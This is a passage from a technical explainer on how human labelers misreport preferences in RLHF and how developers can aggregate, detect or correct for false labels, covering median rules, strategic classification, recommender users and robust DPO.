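The method requires that the developer can set each feature anywhere between its minimum and maximum, regardless of the others, so that the possible models form a hyperrectangle (a box with any number of dimensions). The best model then sets every feature with a positive median weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative one to its minimum. In effect, labelers take a majority vote on each feature. A labeler who wants more warnings can only hurt herself by voting for fewer, and exaggerating how much she wants them doesn't make her vote count for more.

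Without the box, a labeler can again gain by lying. For example, three labelers comparing the earlier answers A and B might have weights for detail and warnings of (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1.5, 2). The median weights are 1.5 and 1, which give A a score of 1.25 and B a score of 1.125, so A wins. The first labeler prefers B, which gives her 2.25 points instead of 2. If she claims not to care about warnings, their median weight drops to 0 and B wins. Her lie about warnings gets her more detail because the answer with fewer warnings is also the more detailed one. Features are often linked in real answers too. A chatbot can't give much more detail, for example, without giving a longer answer.

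Linear rewards are another strong assumption. Someone who likes one joke in an answer but not five has no single weight for humour. The developer also has to know the relevant features in advance.

Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy choices. A labeler who slightly favours warnings might by chance choose answers that make her seem to oppose them. She can reduce this risk by always choosing the answer with more warnings. The limit on what a labeler can gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit grows with the number of features.

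The limit also depends on which comparisons each labeler sees. Methods of this type usually need good data only about the best model, but here each labeler's comparisons must be informative about every model the developer might train, because a liar could try to steer training towards any of them. If a labeler never saw two answers that differed in their warnings, the developer couldn't learn from her data how she would gain from lying about warnings. She can't make this problem worse, though, because the developer chooses what to show her.

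The trained model can fall short of the best one because the median differs from the average and because of estimation error. Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate that the first loss shrinks as the number of labelers grows, while their upper limit on the second grows in proportion to that number. To keep this upper limit constant while doubling the number of labelers, a developer would need about four times as many comparisons from each labeler, or eight times as many in total. The limit on estimation error remains even if all labelers want the same thing.

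Their claim about the first kind of loss is too optimistic. The proof treats the median and the average as converging when there are many labelers, but this happens only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose 60% of labelers put a weight of −1 on warnings and 40% put a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so more warnings would increase total welfare, but the median is −1 however many labelers the developer hires. A rule that gives no weight to exaggeration also gives none to real differences in how much people care. Unlike a median, payments could take those differences into account.

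### When a label shows only a direction

A more recent result about ordinary RLHF seems to contradict this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLHF becomes strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer, rewards are linear, and the trained model faces the same mix of questions as the labelers did.

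Wojtowicz and colleagues first consider a developer who pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. The model's average effect on people's welfare is then the same as if someone drew a labeler at random for each question and copied her choice. If each labeler's honest answer is always the one she prefers, she can misreport only by voting for the other one. That would make the model choose her less preferred answer more often, so honesty is her best strategy. They call rules of this kind *voting by issues*. If every labeler has the same chance of being drawn on every question, the rule is a *random dictatorship*.

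Bradley-Terry labelers can also exaggerate. Suppose one of ten labelers prefers A by a reward gap of 0.41, so she honestly picks it 60% of the time. If she always picks it instead, A's share of all the votes rises by 4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always helps the labeler, and that there is no best lie because a slightly bigger one would always help a little more. But the gain is small for someone with a strong preference, since a labeler who already picks A 99% of the time could raise its share by only 0.1 percentage points.

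So the two papers agree, but they make different assumptions about what labelers can control. Kleine Buening and colleagues let a labeler choose how often she picks each answer, which allows her to exaggerate, while in the 2026 limit she can choose only which answer to favor. Picking the answer you slightly prefer every time counts as misreporting in the 2025 model because it hides from the developer how close the choice was, though few people would call it lying.

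The 2026 result doesn't cover the colour example, where two people changed the winner just by reversing the direction of a choice, because the developer there uses the labels differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers at a time, with probabilities that reflect the votes. Lying about green and blue then makes the model choose green over blue more often, without making it choose red over blue. In the colour example, the developer uses all the comparisons to find the single highest-scoring answer, so a lie about one pair can decide the result for another pair. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, so a developer who trains heavily on the reward can't rely on the 2026 guarantee.

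Random dictatorship can also serve the group poorly. Suppose one of ten users has a severe allergy, and it's worth 90 points to her if a recipe chatbot always asks about allergies. The other nine find the question mildly annoying and would each lose 1 point. Always asking is worth 81 points to the group. A model that follows a random user asks only 10% of the time, which is worth 8.1 points on average, while even tossing a coin would be worth 40.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. As in this example, the problem arises when a few people have a strong preference and many have a weak opposing one.

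They also calculated this loss of welfare for four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. A random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, and lost less where majorities were larger. Some people in the chatbot data would still have been worse off than with a model that chose at random, though this was also true of RLHF and of a model that maximised total welfare. The calculations treat the recorded choices as honest, so they measure how much welfare the rule loses, not whether it makes people more honest.

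A developer that wants this guarantee has to fix each labeler's weight before seeing any answers. If it gave more weight to labelers whose answers it found convincing, labelers would have a reason to write what it wanted to see.

### When someone can check the answer later

Sometimes a developer has a good reason to change the weights given to people's answers. Hao and Duan study a platform that collects reports over many rounds and later learns the right answers. For example, a navigation company might ask drivers how likely it is that a road is congested, fine-tune a language model on their combined answers, and later check those answers against road sensors. Hao and Duan assume that the people reporting want more influence or pay and don't care what the language model says.

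Hao and Duan prove that the median can leave a lasting error in this setting, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the road is congested and five drivers put the probability of congestion at 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 100%. The median is 25%, which gives a squared error of 0.56. If the fifth driver is right every time and the others are always this far off, the median will still have that error after a thousand rounds, while following the fifth driver would have produced none.

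Their mechanism starts with equal weights and lowers each worker's weight after every round:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,(1-\alpha e),$$

where $e$ is the worker's average squared error in that round and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The platform then uses the weighted average of the reports. For five workers and 500 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.054. A worker with a squared error of 0.01 in every round would keep about 77% of her original weight. One who always answered "50%" would have an error of 0.25 and keep about 0.1%.

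Honesty is the best strategy because squared error, like the logarithmic score in peer prediction, is a proper scoring rule. If a worker believes that the probability of congestion is $q$ and reports $r$, she expects an error of

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $r=q$. The exact form of the penalty matters. A common alternative, known as Hedge, multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta e}$ in each round, where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\eta = 1$, a worker who believes that the probability is 70% would expect to keep more weight by reporting about 80%. Another common approach estimates each worker's accuracy from agreement with the others, which gives workers a reason to side with the majority.

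Under Hao and Duan's mechanism, the average error approaches that of the best single worker, and the gap halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If 5% of the checks are wrong, a worker's best report still differs from her true belief by at most 5 percentage points. In a test of fine-tuning GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to judge whether radio channels were in use, the mechanism corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the median did.

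This is compatible with the 2025 paper's case for the median because the two papers have different aims. Hao and Duan want to find out who is right about a fact, while Kleine Buening and colleagues want a fair compromise between people with different tastes, where no sensor can determine who is right.

Hao and Duan's proof covers only reports that someone will check. It would not extend to matters of opinion if a developer combined the two methods by checking labelers on factual questions and giving the accurate ones more weight on opinion questions. A labeler with a political agenda could answer the factual questions carefully to build up her weight, then use it on the questions that nobody can check.

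### People who don't want a better model

These methods assume that people want influence or a model that suits them. The translator wants a model that translates badly. In the 2025 framework, that is her true preference, so even a perfectly strategyproof rule would encourage her to express it. The developer would learn which model she wants, but not which translation she thinks is better.

A labeler who fears exposure may misreport for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, so a rule that handles exaggeration well doesn't help her. The pessimistic median could make her fears worse, because it requires a separate set of weights for each labeler. To fit them, the developer has to link all her answers, which produces a profile of her tastes. Ordinary RLHF can pool the answers without names. As with payments, a trusted outside organisation could do the calculation and pass on only the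 medians to the developer.

A median limits the damage saboteurs can do. In the first example, suppose the people whose ideal values are 2 and 4 want the chatbot to fail, and both report 100. The median moves from 5 to 8, which one of the others honestly wanted. If the person at 5 also reports 100, the median becomes 100. The median stays within the range of honest answers only while fewer than half the people misreport in the same direction.

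A much smaller group can reverse a close vote. If 60 of 100 labelers want more warnings and 40 want fewer, 11 of the 60 can change the result by switching sides. Shared suspicion of the developer could easily produce a group that size.

The developer can check which results false ratings could have reversed. Suppose it estimates, perhaps from a list experiment, that at most 15% of its labelers falsify their ratings out of distrust. If the recorded majority on a feature is larger than 65 to 35, that side would have won even if all of those labelers had falsely voted for it. A narrower majority might be the result of distrust, so the developer should investigate it before training on that feature.

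## Anticipating how people adapt to a learning rule

Rules like the median give people less reason to exaggerate. A developer can also predict how people will adapt to its rule and allow for that in advance. *Strategic classification*, the study of learning rules applied to people who change their data in response, has developed this approach for decisions such as loans and school admissions. The method works best when the data are hard to fake, and ratings usually aren't.

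### Moving the pass mark

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, imagine a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it starts admitting children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which the decision-maker first publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then decides whether to change their data, at a cost that both sides know. The decision-maker wants to accept those who qualified before they changed anything. Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1, so people will change their data to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the change costs them less than 2.

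Suppose a developer uses a test to hire labelers, and people whose true score is above 50 do good work. Applicants can raise their scores without getting better at the work, perhaps by buying leaked questions, at a cost of 0.2 per point. Since passing is worth 2 to them, they will raise their scores by up to 10 points. With a pass mark of 50, everyone whose true score is above 40 will pass. The developer should therefore set the mark at 60, so that only people whose true score is above 50 pass.

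| True score | Pass mark 50 | Pass mark 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Pays 1.0 and passes | Fails |
| 52 | Passes | Pays 1.6 and passes |
| 58 | Passes | Pays 0.4 and passes |
| 65 | Passes | Passes |

The higher mark makes every decision correct, but qualified applicants have to make an extra effort because others might cheat. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes this point with the same pass mark, noting that the decision-maker could easily have recognised these applicants as qualified.

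No single pass mark works if some people find cheating harder. Suppose half of the applicants can add only 5 points to their true scores, while the rest can add 10. A mark of 60 then rejects applicants from the first half with true scores between 50 and 55, who would have done good work. A mark of 55 admits them, but it also admits applicants from the other half with true scores between 45 and 50, who would not. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* finds that whenever cheating is harder for one group, the rule that suits the decision-maker best reinforces the inequality.

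Hardt and colleagues prove that a developer can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples of qualified and unqualified people if the developer knows how much effort cheating takes and the effort follows a simple formula. In this formula, each position has a score, and moving up takes effort equal to the difference between the two scores. If the effort can follow any formula, even getting close to the best rule can take an impractical amount of computing.

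### Retraining instead of predicting

A developer that doesn't know the costs could retrain whenever people adapt. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this in 2020 as part of *performative prediction*, which covers any model whose use changes the data it is meant to predict. RLHF is an example if people change how they rate a model after learning what their ratings do. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues showed that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, and that repeated retraining can overcome people's adaptation under certain conditions.

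However, retraining can also settle on a poor rule. Suppose that true scores in the hiring example are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the developer starts with a mark of 50. People between 40 and 50 all raise their scores to exactly 50, and the developer later finds that they do bad work. The developer then raises the mark one point at a time until at least half of the people bunched at it turn out to be qualified. This happens at 55, where the bunch contains people with true scores from 45 to 55. The final rule makes the wrong decision about 5% of applicants, whereas a developer who had predicted the cheating would have set the mark at 60 from the start and made no mistakes.

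### An experiment with phones in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) used real money to test predictions of how people adapt to a learning rule. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limit. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people it classified as, for example, high earners. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who agreed to keep the app for about 16 weeks.

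The researchers set random weekly challenges to measure how hard each habit was to fake. One person might earn 12 shillings per incoming call, up to 250 shillings, while another earned money for a different habit. In other weeks, participants got a flat payment so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. The model assumes that $d$ extra actions cost a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, so each one is harder than the last. Someone who earns $\beta$ per action will then add $\beta/c$ actions. The researchers estimated that paying one US cent per action would lead a person to make about 2 extra calls or send about 29 extra texts.

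They then chose a rule that would fit people's behaviour after they had responded to it. With a single habit, this means finding the weight $\beta$ and constant $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \alpha - \beta\left(x_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get, $x_i$ is how often they normally do the thing, and $c_i$ is their cost of faking it. Standard training leaves out $\beta/c_i$.

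If everyone could fake equally well, the researchers would have needed to change only the constant, much as the developer moved the pass mark. But someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. A high count could therefore indicate either a high income or a talent for faking, and the adjusted rule relied less on the habits where the two were hardest to tell apart. The table shows what each rule for detecting high earners paid per action, in US cents.

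| Habit | Cost of faking ($c$) | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.037 | +0.065 | not used |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | not used | −0.121 |

When participants could see the whole rule, the standard version typically missed the right payment by $3.68 and the adjusted version by $3.48, which is 5% less. When they knew only that the app was looking for high earners, the errors were almost the same ($3.55 and $3.53). Across all the traits tested, the adjusted rules did 12% better when participants could see the whole rule and 1% better when they couldn't.

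The evidence for the adjusted rule is encouraging but weak. The two disclosed versions of the income rule had only 90 and 74 person-weeks of data. The adjusted rule's error was also lower than the $3.58 the researchers had expected if nobody faked anything, so luck probably explains part of its advantage. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule could do much better than paying everyone the same.

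Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining using the costs they had measured. Retraining came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then got worse. Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 17% on average, but that of the adjusted rules by only 6%, which may be their most useful finding for a developer who wants to earn trust by being open.

### When lying is free

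A labeler can report a false preference with one click, as quickly as a true one. If a point in the hiring test cost 0.002 instead of 0.2, applicants could add 1,000 points. Everyone would reach any pass mark on a 100-point scale, so raising the pass mark would achieve nothing. Ratings are closer to the nurse's messages about drug doses, where a false message was as easy to send as a true one. Those messages were informative only to the extent that she and the developer wanted the same thing.

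Feedback also lacks two things that made the Kenyan correction possible. Everyone there wanted the app to classify them as high earners, so the researchers knew which way people would adapt, whereas labelers may try to change a model's behavior in different ways. The researchers could also compare the app's guesses with incomes they had already recorded, but a developer has no record of labelers' true preferences.

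What people do can therefore be better evidence of their preferences than a rating, if faking it would take them time or money. Suppose the translator who fears training her replacement has to turn whichever machine translation she chooses into a finished text. If the clumsier one takes her ten extra minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, choosing it costs her $5, while a false label was worth only 4 cents to her in the earlier example. Unlike the higher pass mark, this arrangement puts no extra burden on honest people, because the translation they prefer is also the one that saves them work.

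Behaviour that takes time or effort has its own problems as feedback. A user may spend a long time on an answer because it is useful or because it is confusing, and some people can more easily waste ten minutes than others. Recording what people do with an answer also means watching them more closely, which would worry anyone who already fears exposure.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, even argue that ratings may need less correction than behaviour. On a video platform, what a user watches influences what she sees next, so she may skip a video she would enjoy in order to shape her feed. A like button lets her do this without giving up any entertainment, and they conclude that the platform can take such feedback at face value. But their model assumes that the user and the platform want the same thing. The less a user believes this, the stronger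 the case for relying on behaviour that she would have to give up entertainment to distort. Even people who trust a system use ratings selectively, as the music-player experiment showed.

### Users who plan ahead

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, study users who consider the long-term effects of their clicks. In their model, a platform announces how it will learn from a user and then keeps updating its beliefs about her. A *naive* user always does what she likes best at the moment, while a *strategic* user works out what the platform will eventually believe about her and chooses the behavior that gets her the best recommendations in the long run, taking into account the effort involved.

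Cen and colleagues give the example of a film service that recognises only three types of user: those who like horror, those who like comedy, and those who like everything. Suppose a woman likes 8 of its 10 horror films and 2 of its 10 comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as liking everything and shows her an even mix, of which she enjoys half. If she ignores the two comedies, it shows her almost nothing but horror, and she enjoys about 80% of her recommendations. The service benefits too, since its goal is clicks and she now clicks more often. Cen and colleagues prove that planning by users never hurts a platform whose goals exactly match theirs, as long as the platform keeps the same algorithm.

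Suppose the service changes its algorithm to stop recommending violent films, including all the horror films she likes. She had been avoiding comedies only to keep them out of her recommendations, and she may now start clicking on the two she likes. But the service has never seen her click on a comedy, so it expects to lose her clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that even a tiny change to an algorithm can make such predictions almost as wrong as possible. This can happen even if the platform's model of its users is detailed enough to describe their current behaviour almost perfectly. With naive users, the same data would give reliable predictions.

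AI developers regularly collect feedback for one purpose and reuse it for another. For example, a user who wants her assistant to be brief might give every long answer a thumbs-down, even the ones she finds excellent. Her ratings work well for personalising her own assistant. But if the developer later uses them to train a model for everybody, that model will learn that those excellent answers were bad.

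Collecting more behaviour may not solve the problem. If a platform stops trusting likes and instead measures how long people look at each post, Cen and colleagues warn that users who find out may start changing how they scroll and trust the platform less. They recommend a *trustworthy* algorithm, which has to meet two conditions:

- A user can't do better in the long run by planning ahead than by behaving naively.
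- A naive user gets at least a certain level of benefit, which they write as κ.

The second condition is needed because a service that recommended only videos everybody hates would also give users no reason to plan. To meet both conditions, Cen and colleagues suggest letting users choose between several algorithms and giving them easy ways to complain. A setting for short answers, for instance, would let the user in the example ask for brevity directly and rate each answer on its merits.

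This definition concerns what an algorithm does for people who understand it. Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out how people perceive the platform, so users could still distrust an algorithm that meets both conditions. Someone who doesn't believe the short-answer setting works will keep giving long answers a thumbs-down.

### Exaggerating what sets people apart

Haupt and colleagues studied how planning affects minorities. Suppose a developer wants to know which users would like answers in Welsh. A bilingual user likes good answers in either language, but if she praises English ones, the developer may conclude that she doesn't need Welsh. She therefore rates English answers poorly or not at all, and praises every Welsh answer, including bad ones. The developer then wrongly concludes that Welsh speakers dislike answers in English and care little about quality.

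The paper's model has a video platform and two groups of users, a majority and a minority. Each group has its own favourite kind of video, and both enjoy mainstream videos. The platform first records what people choose from a random selection, then recommends one kind to each person. In the main example, majority users watch the videos they enjoy. Minority users skip every mainstream video, because watching one would make them look like the majority. They also watch every minority video, even those they don't enjoy. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the whole group stopped, because the platform would then estimate the group's tastes more accurately.

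The skipping is the more convincing half of this example. The platform's rule already recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched no other kind, so a minority user who skips the other videos gains nothing by watching minority videos she dislikes. Watching them would make sense if the platform required positive evidence that she belonged to the minority.

It is unclear how many people behave like this. In a survey by Haupt and colleagues, nearly 60% of respondents said they deliberately shaped their TikTok feeds, and some said they watched videos to the end just because the videos belonged to the right category. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that such behaviour will be fairly limited because users put little thought into it, and suggests that more open communication about preferences would reduce it further. Neither source measured the behaviour directly, since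 the paper makes a prediction and the survey relied on self-reports.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that a platform could promise not to draw conclusions from content that everybody likes. A developer could similarly promise that praising an English answer will never make the system use less Welsh, though this would help only if users believed it. The platform could also act as if minorities were larger than they appear in the data, which requires no promise and gives their members less reason to exaggerate.

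Honest ratings don't always protect minority users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. If everyone rates honestly, majority users get their favourite items while minority users get popular items they don't like. Under some conditions, majority users can overrate items that the minority prefers and so improve the minority's recommendations without harming their own. A developer whose system ignores small groups therefore has to fix the system as well as ask for honest ratings.

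### When people doubt the announced rule

Any correction for adaptation needs an estimate of how people respond to the rule, which depends on what they believe the rule is. As Cen and colleagues note in their paper on the music player, someone who wants to avoid a feed full of cats may watch a cat video without liking it if he thinks Instagram tracks only likes, but skip it if he thinks Instagram also tracks viewing time.

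*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that when a decision-maker keeps its rule secret but assumes that people have guessed it correctly, even small errors in their guesses can make its correction fail completely. That result concerns honest mistakes, but distrust could have a similar effect after a rule is published. Suppose some applicants for the labeling job think there is only an even chance that the developer will honour a pass. A pass is then worth 1 to them instead of 2, so they will add at most 5 points to their scores. With the mark at 60, the developer rejects those with true scores between 50 and 55, just as it would if cheating cost them twice as much.

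A rough estimate can still be useful if it gets the direction right. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a rule that ignored manipulation had an average squared error of nearly 4,000, while one that used the correct costs had an error of 1.9. Doubling the costs and leaving out the links between behaviours raised the error to 10.8. They also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the challenges. These predictions implied costs that were generally too low and correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule based on the implied costs did substantially better in simulations for one trait and barely worse for the other.

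A developer could copy the Kenyan method by truthfully telling randomly chosen labelers that their ratings will have more influence on the model, then seeing how their ratings change. It should ask everyone the same question in the same words. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people to judge in a certain way shifted the preferences they gave, and that in some tasks rewording the question was enough. A developer could easily mistake these shifts for strategic behaviour, though they have nothing to do with distrust.

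Distrust can also reverse the response. Suppose that 60% of labelers really prefer answer A. In a test with labelers who trust the developer, the announcement raises A's share to 65%, so the developer decides to subtract 5 points from future results. Labelers who distrust the developer may respond to the same announcement by marking down the answer they think it wants, which lowers A's share to 55%. Subtracting 5 points then gives 50%, twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected figure. To avoid this, the developer would need separate estimates for people who trust it and people who don't. But those who trust it least are the least likely to take part in its test or say which group they belong to.

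## Detecting false preference labels and training in spite of them

Preference labels alone don't contain enough information for a developer to find and remove the false ones that distrustful labelers give. Suppose one labeler likes short answers and says so honestly in 500 comparisons. Another likes long answers, but she believes the reviewer wants short ones and fears for her job, so she makes the same choices as the first. Their records are identical, so the developer can't use them to determine which labeler was honest.

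Labels alone cannot distinguish a strategic labeler from an honest one under Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of misreporting. They define a strategic labeler as someone who picks answers with the probabilities of a reward function other than her own. An honest person could have exactly that function, and the two would be equally likely to produce any given set of labels. A test based only on labels that flags 90% of the people imitating such a person must therefore also flag 90% of the honest people who share that person's preferences. Collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the preferences a labeler reports, but doesn't show whether she holds them.

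Single labels are hard to judge even for someone who knows the true preferences. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a developer who knows the reward gap $d$ between two answers and has one label, which is as likely to be reversed as not. The best possible guess about whether someone reversed it is still wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

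Guesses about which labels are false are wrong 40% of the time for a gap of 0.41 and 10% of the time for a gap of 2.2, because honest labelers sometimes choose the answer they like less. False labels are usually rarer than in this example, which makes them even harder to identify. If only 3% of labels are reversed, a label that contradicts the true preference is more likely to be honest than reversed unless the gap exceeds ln(97/3), or about 3.5. At that gap, honest labelers would choose the answer they prefer 97% of the time.

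### Evidence from outside the labels

A developer can check labelers by including comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct sum and an incorrect one. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, while a careful labeler who gets 95% of such questions right has a 91% chance. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer gets all ten wrong, which a random clicker would do about once in a thousand tries. This check misses a translator who lies only about translations, because they will get the sums right.

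The repeat checks described earlier also expose random clicking, but a consistent liar passes them. Checking the finished model's quality doesn't help either. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that developers pool each labeler's work with other people's, and often with AI-generated data, so it is nearly impossible to trace a model's faults to one person.

People's behavior outside the ratings can contradict what they report. If a translator rates clumsier translations higher but keeps copying the alternatives into the texts she delivers, her ratings probably don't express her real opinion. A single contradiction could be a slip, so the developer would need to see a pattern.

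None of these checks is specific to distrust. A developer can measure its effect by varying what it tells people about how their answers will be used and seeing whether the answers change.

### Varying the stated use

The trial suggested earlier in connection with fear of the reviewer varied who would see the ratings. The following design varies what happens to them, using translators who may fear training their own replacements:

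1. Recruit 3,000 translators who haven't labeled for the developer before, and divide them at random into three groups of 1,000. They should be new because people in the ultimatum game experiments went on playing as if they were training an AI after the researchers told them that the training was over.
2. Tell the first group that a university will collect their answers and publish only totals, and that nobody will train a model on them. Tell the second group that the developer will train its next translation model on their answers. Tell the third group the same, but add that a contract bars the developer from using the model to replace them and sets a penalty payable to them.
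3. Give everyone the same pay, time limits and comparisons. Some comparisons should be about translations and others about something harmless, such as which of two recipes is clearer.
4. Make every statement true. The developer has to give up training on the first group's answers and sign the contract with the third.
5. Write down in advance which way the answers should shift if people are afraid.

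Suppose these are the results, with one comparison of each kind per person:

| What people heard | Chose the better translation | Chose the clearer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 60% | 71% |
| Training | 48% | 70% |
| Training, with a contract | 58% | 71% |

The share of people choosing the better translation falls by 12 percentage points when they expect the developer to train on their answers. The share for recipes falls by 1 point, which may reflect a general change in how carefully people work. Subtracting that change gives an estimated effect of 11 points, with a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17 points.

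The third group helps separate distrust from other motives. A translator who exaggerates to get a model that suits her taste has the same reason to do so with or without the contract. If people return to answering accurately when the contract protects their jobs, fear of how the model will be used is the better explanation.

As in the earlier trial, a finding of no difference would be ambiguous, because some people may not believe what they are told. An outside organisation should therefore ask participants afterwards what they thought would happen to their answers. Participants may also compare notices in a group chat and become suspicious of all of them. The developer could avoid this by giving whole teams the same notice, but it would then need more participants, because colleagues tend to answer alike. The test estimates only the average shift in answers on the subjects it covers, so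 it can't identify individuals who misreport.

### When the majority decides who is reliable

Many developers judge labelers by how often they agree with one another. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate how often doctors made mistakes when nobody knew the truth about the patient. In its simplest form, with two possible answers to each question, it works like this:

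1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy, $a$, from how often she gave the provisional answer.
3. Work out the answers again, giving each labeler's vote a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

A labeler who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right half the time gets zero. The full version estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can detect that a doctor often misses a disease but rarely diagnoses one that isn't there. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that Luo and colleagues mention, adapts the idea to preference comparisons by giving each labeler a single probability of reporting the true preference.

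All of these methods assume that each question has one true answer. That is reasonable when labelers are checking whether a response breaks a written policy, but it can cause serious errors in matters of taste. Suppose 70 labelers in 100 like detailed answers and 30 like brief ones, and each picks the kind they like 90% of the time. The detailed answer will nearly always win the majority vote, so the method estimates an accuracy of about 90% for the 70 and about 10% for the 30. The minority's votes then get a weight of −2.2, which means each of these honest labelers' votes for brevity counts as evidence in favour of detail.

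Fear can make the method misjudge honest labelers in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 labelers dislike a new warning message, but 50 of them say they like it because they think management does. The recorded vote is then 70 to 30 in favour, and the 30 who honestly reported disliking the message look unreliable.

A developer could estimate reliability separately for groups of people with similar tastes. This protects an honest minority, but it also protects people who lie in the same way, because they too look like a group with similar tastes.

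### How many of the people a test flags are honest

Suppose 3% of 10,000 labelers misreport, and a developer has combined several kinds of evidence into a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. This is probably better than any real test. It flags 270 of the 300 misreporters and 485 of the 9,700 others, so only about 36% of the 755 people flagged have misreported.

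The test does badly because honest labelers far outnumber misreporters. For half of the flagged people to be misreporters, the test could wrongly flag no more than 2.8% of honest labelers. Testing the 755 flagged people again with an equally good test would help if the two tests' errors were independent. The second test would flag 243 misreporters and about 24 honest labelers, so 91% of the people who failed both would be misreporters. But an honest labeler who fails the first test because of unusual tastes will probably also fail a second test based on similar evidence, so such a test may add little.

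A developer that dismissed everyone who failed once would dismiss 485 people who hadn't misreported. Their colleagues would conclude that disagreeing is dangerous, and more of them might start to hide their opinions. A flag is a reason to look at someone's work again or to ask whether the instructions were clear, but it isn't strong enough evidence for an accusation.

### Random flips and one-sided lies

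If a developer can't find the false labels, it has to train on data that include them. The damage they do depends on their direction as well as their number.

Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and the flip rate is 20% for everyone, perhaps because people click the wrong button. Then 12 of A's supporters are recorded as choosing B, and 8 of B's supporters as choosing A. The recorded split is 56 to 44. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, but A still scores higher. Random flips leave the answer most labelers prefer ahead as long as the flip rate is below 50% and there are enough labels.

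Suppose instead that a third of A's supporters say they prefer B because they fear how choosing A would look, while B's supporters tell the truth. Again, 20 of the 100 labels are false, but the recorded split is 40 to 60, so B wins. Carelessness usually produces errors like those in the first case, while shared distrust usually produces errors like these.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

In 2024, a correction for random flips became a standard starting point for work on noisy preference labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, which measures how badly the model's preferences fit each label. If $f$ is the flip rate, their corrected loss is

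$$\hat L = \frac{(1-f)\,L(\text{recorded label}) - f\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2f},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss. With $f=0.2$, training counts the recorded label 1.33 times and subtracts a third of the loss that the opposite label would have given.

The correction is right on average. Suppose the true label is A, and write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the losses that the two labels would give. The developer records A with probability $1-f$ and B with probability $f$, so the average corrected loss is

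$$\frac{(1-f)\big[(1-f)L_A - fL_B\big] + f\big[(1-f)L_B - fL_A\big]}{1-2f}.$$

The $L_B$ terms cancel, leaving $L_A$ multiplied by $(1-f)^2-f^2$, which equals $1-2f$. Dividing by $1-2f$ gives an average of exactly $L_A$, the loss from the true label.

For simplified models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that is proportional to $1/(1-2f)$, where $f$ is the flip rate. To keep this limit as low as it would be with clean labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as much data when the flip rate is 20%, and 25 times as much when it is 40%. The method assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, which is true when a program adds noise to protect privacy. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate it.

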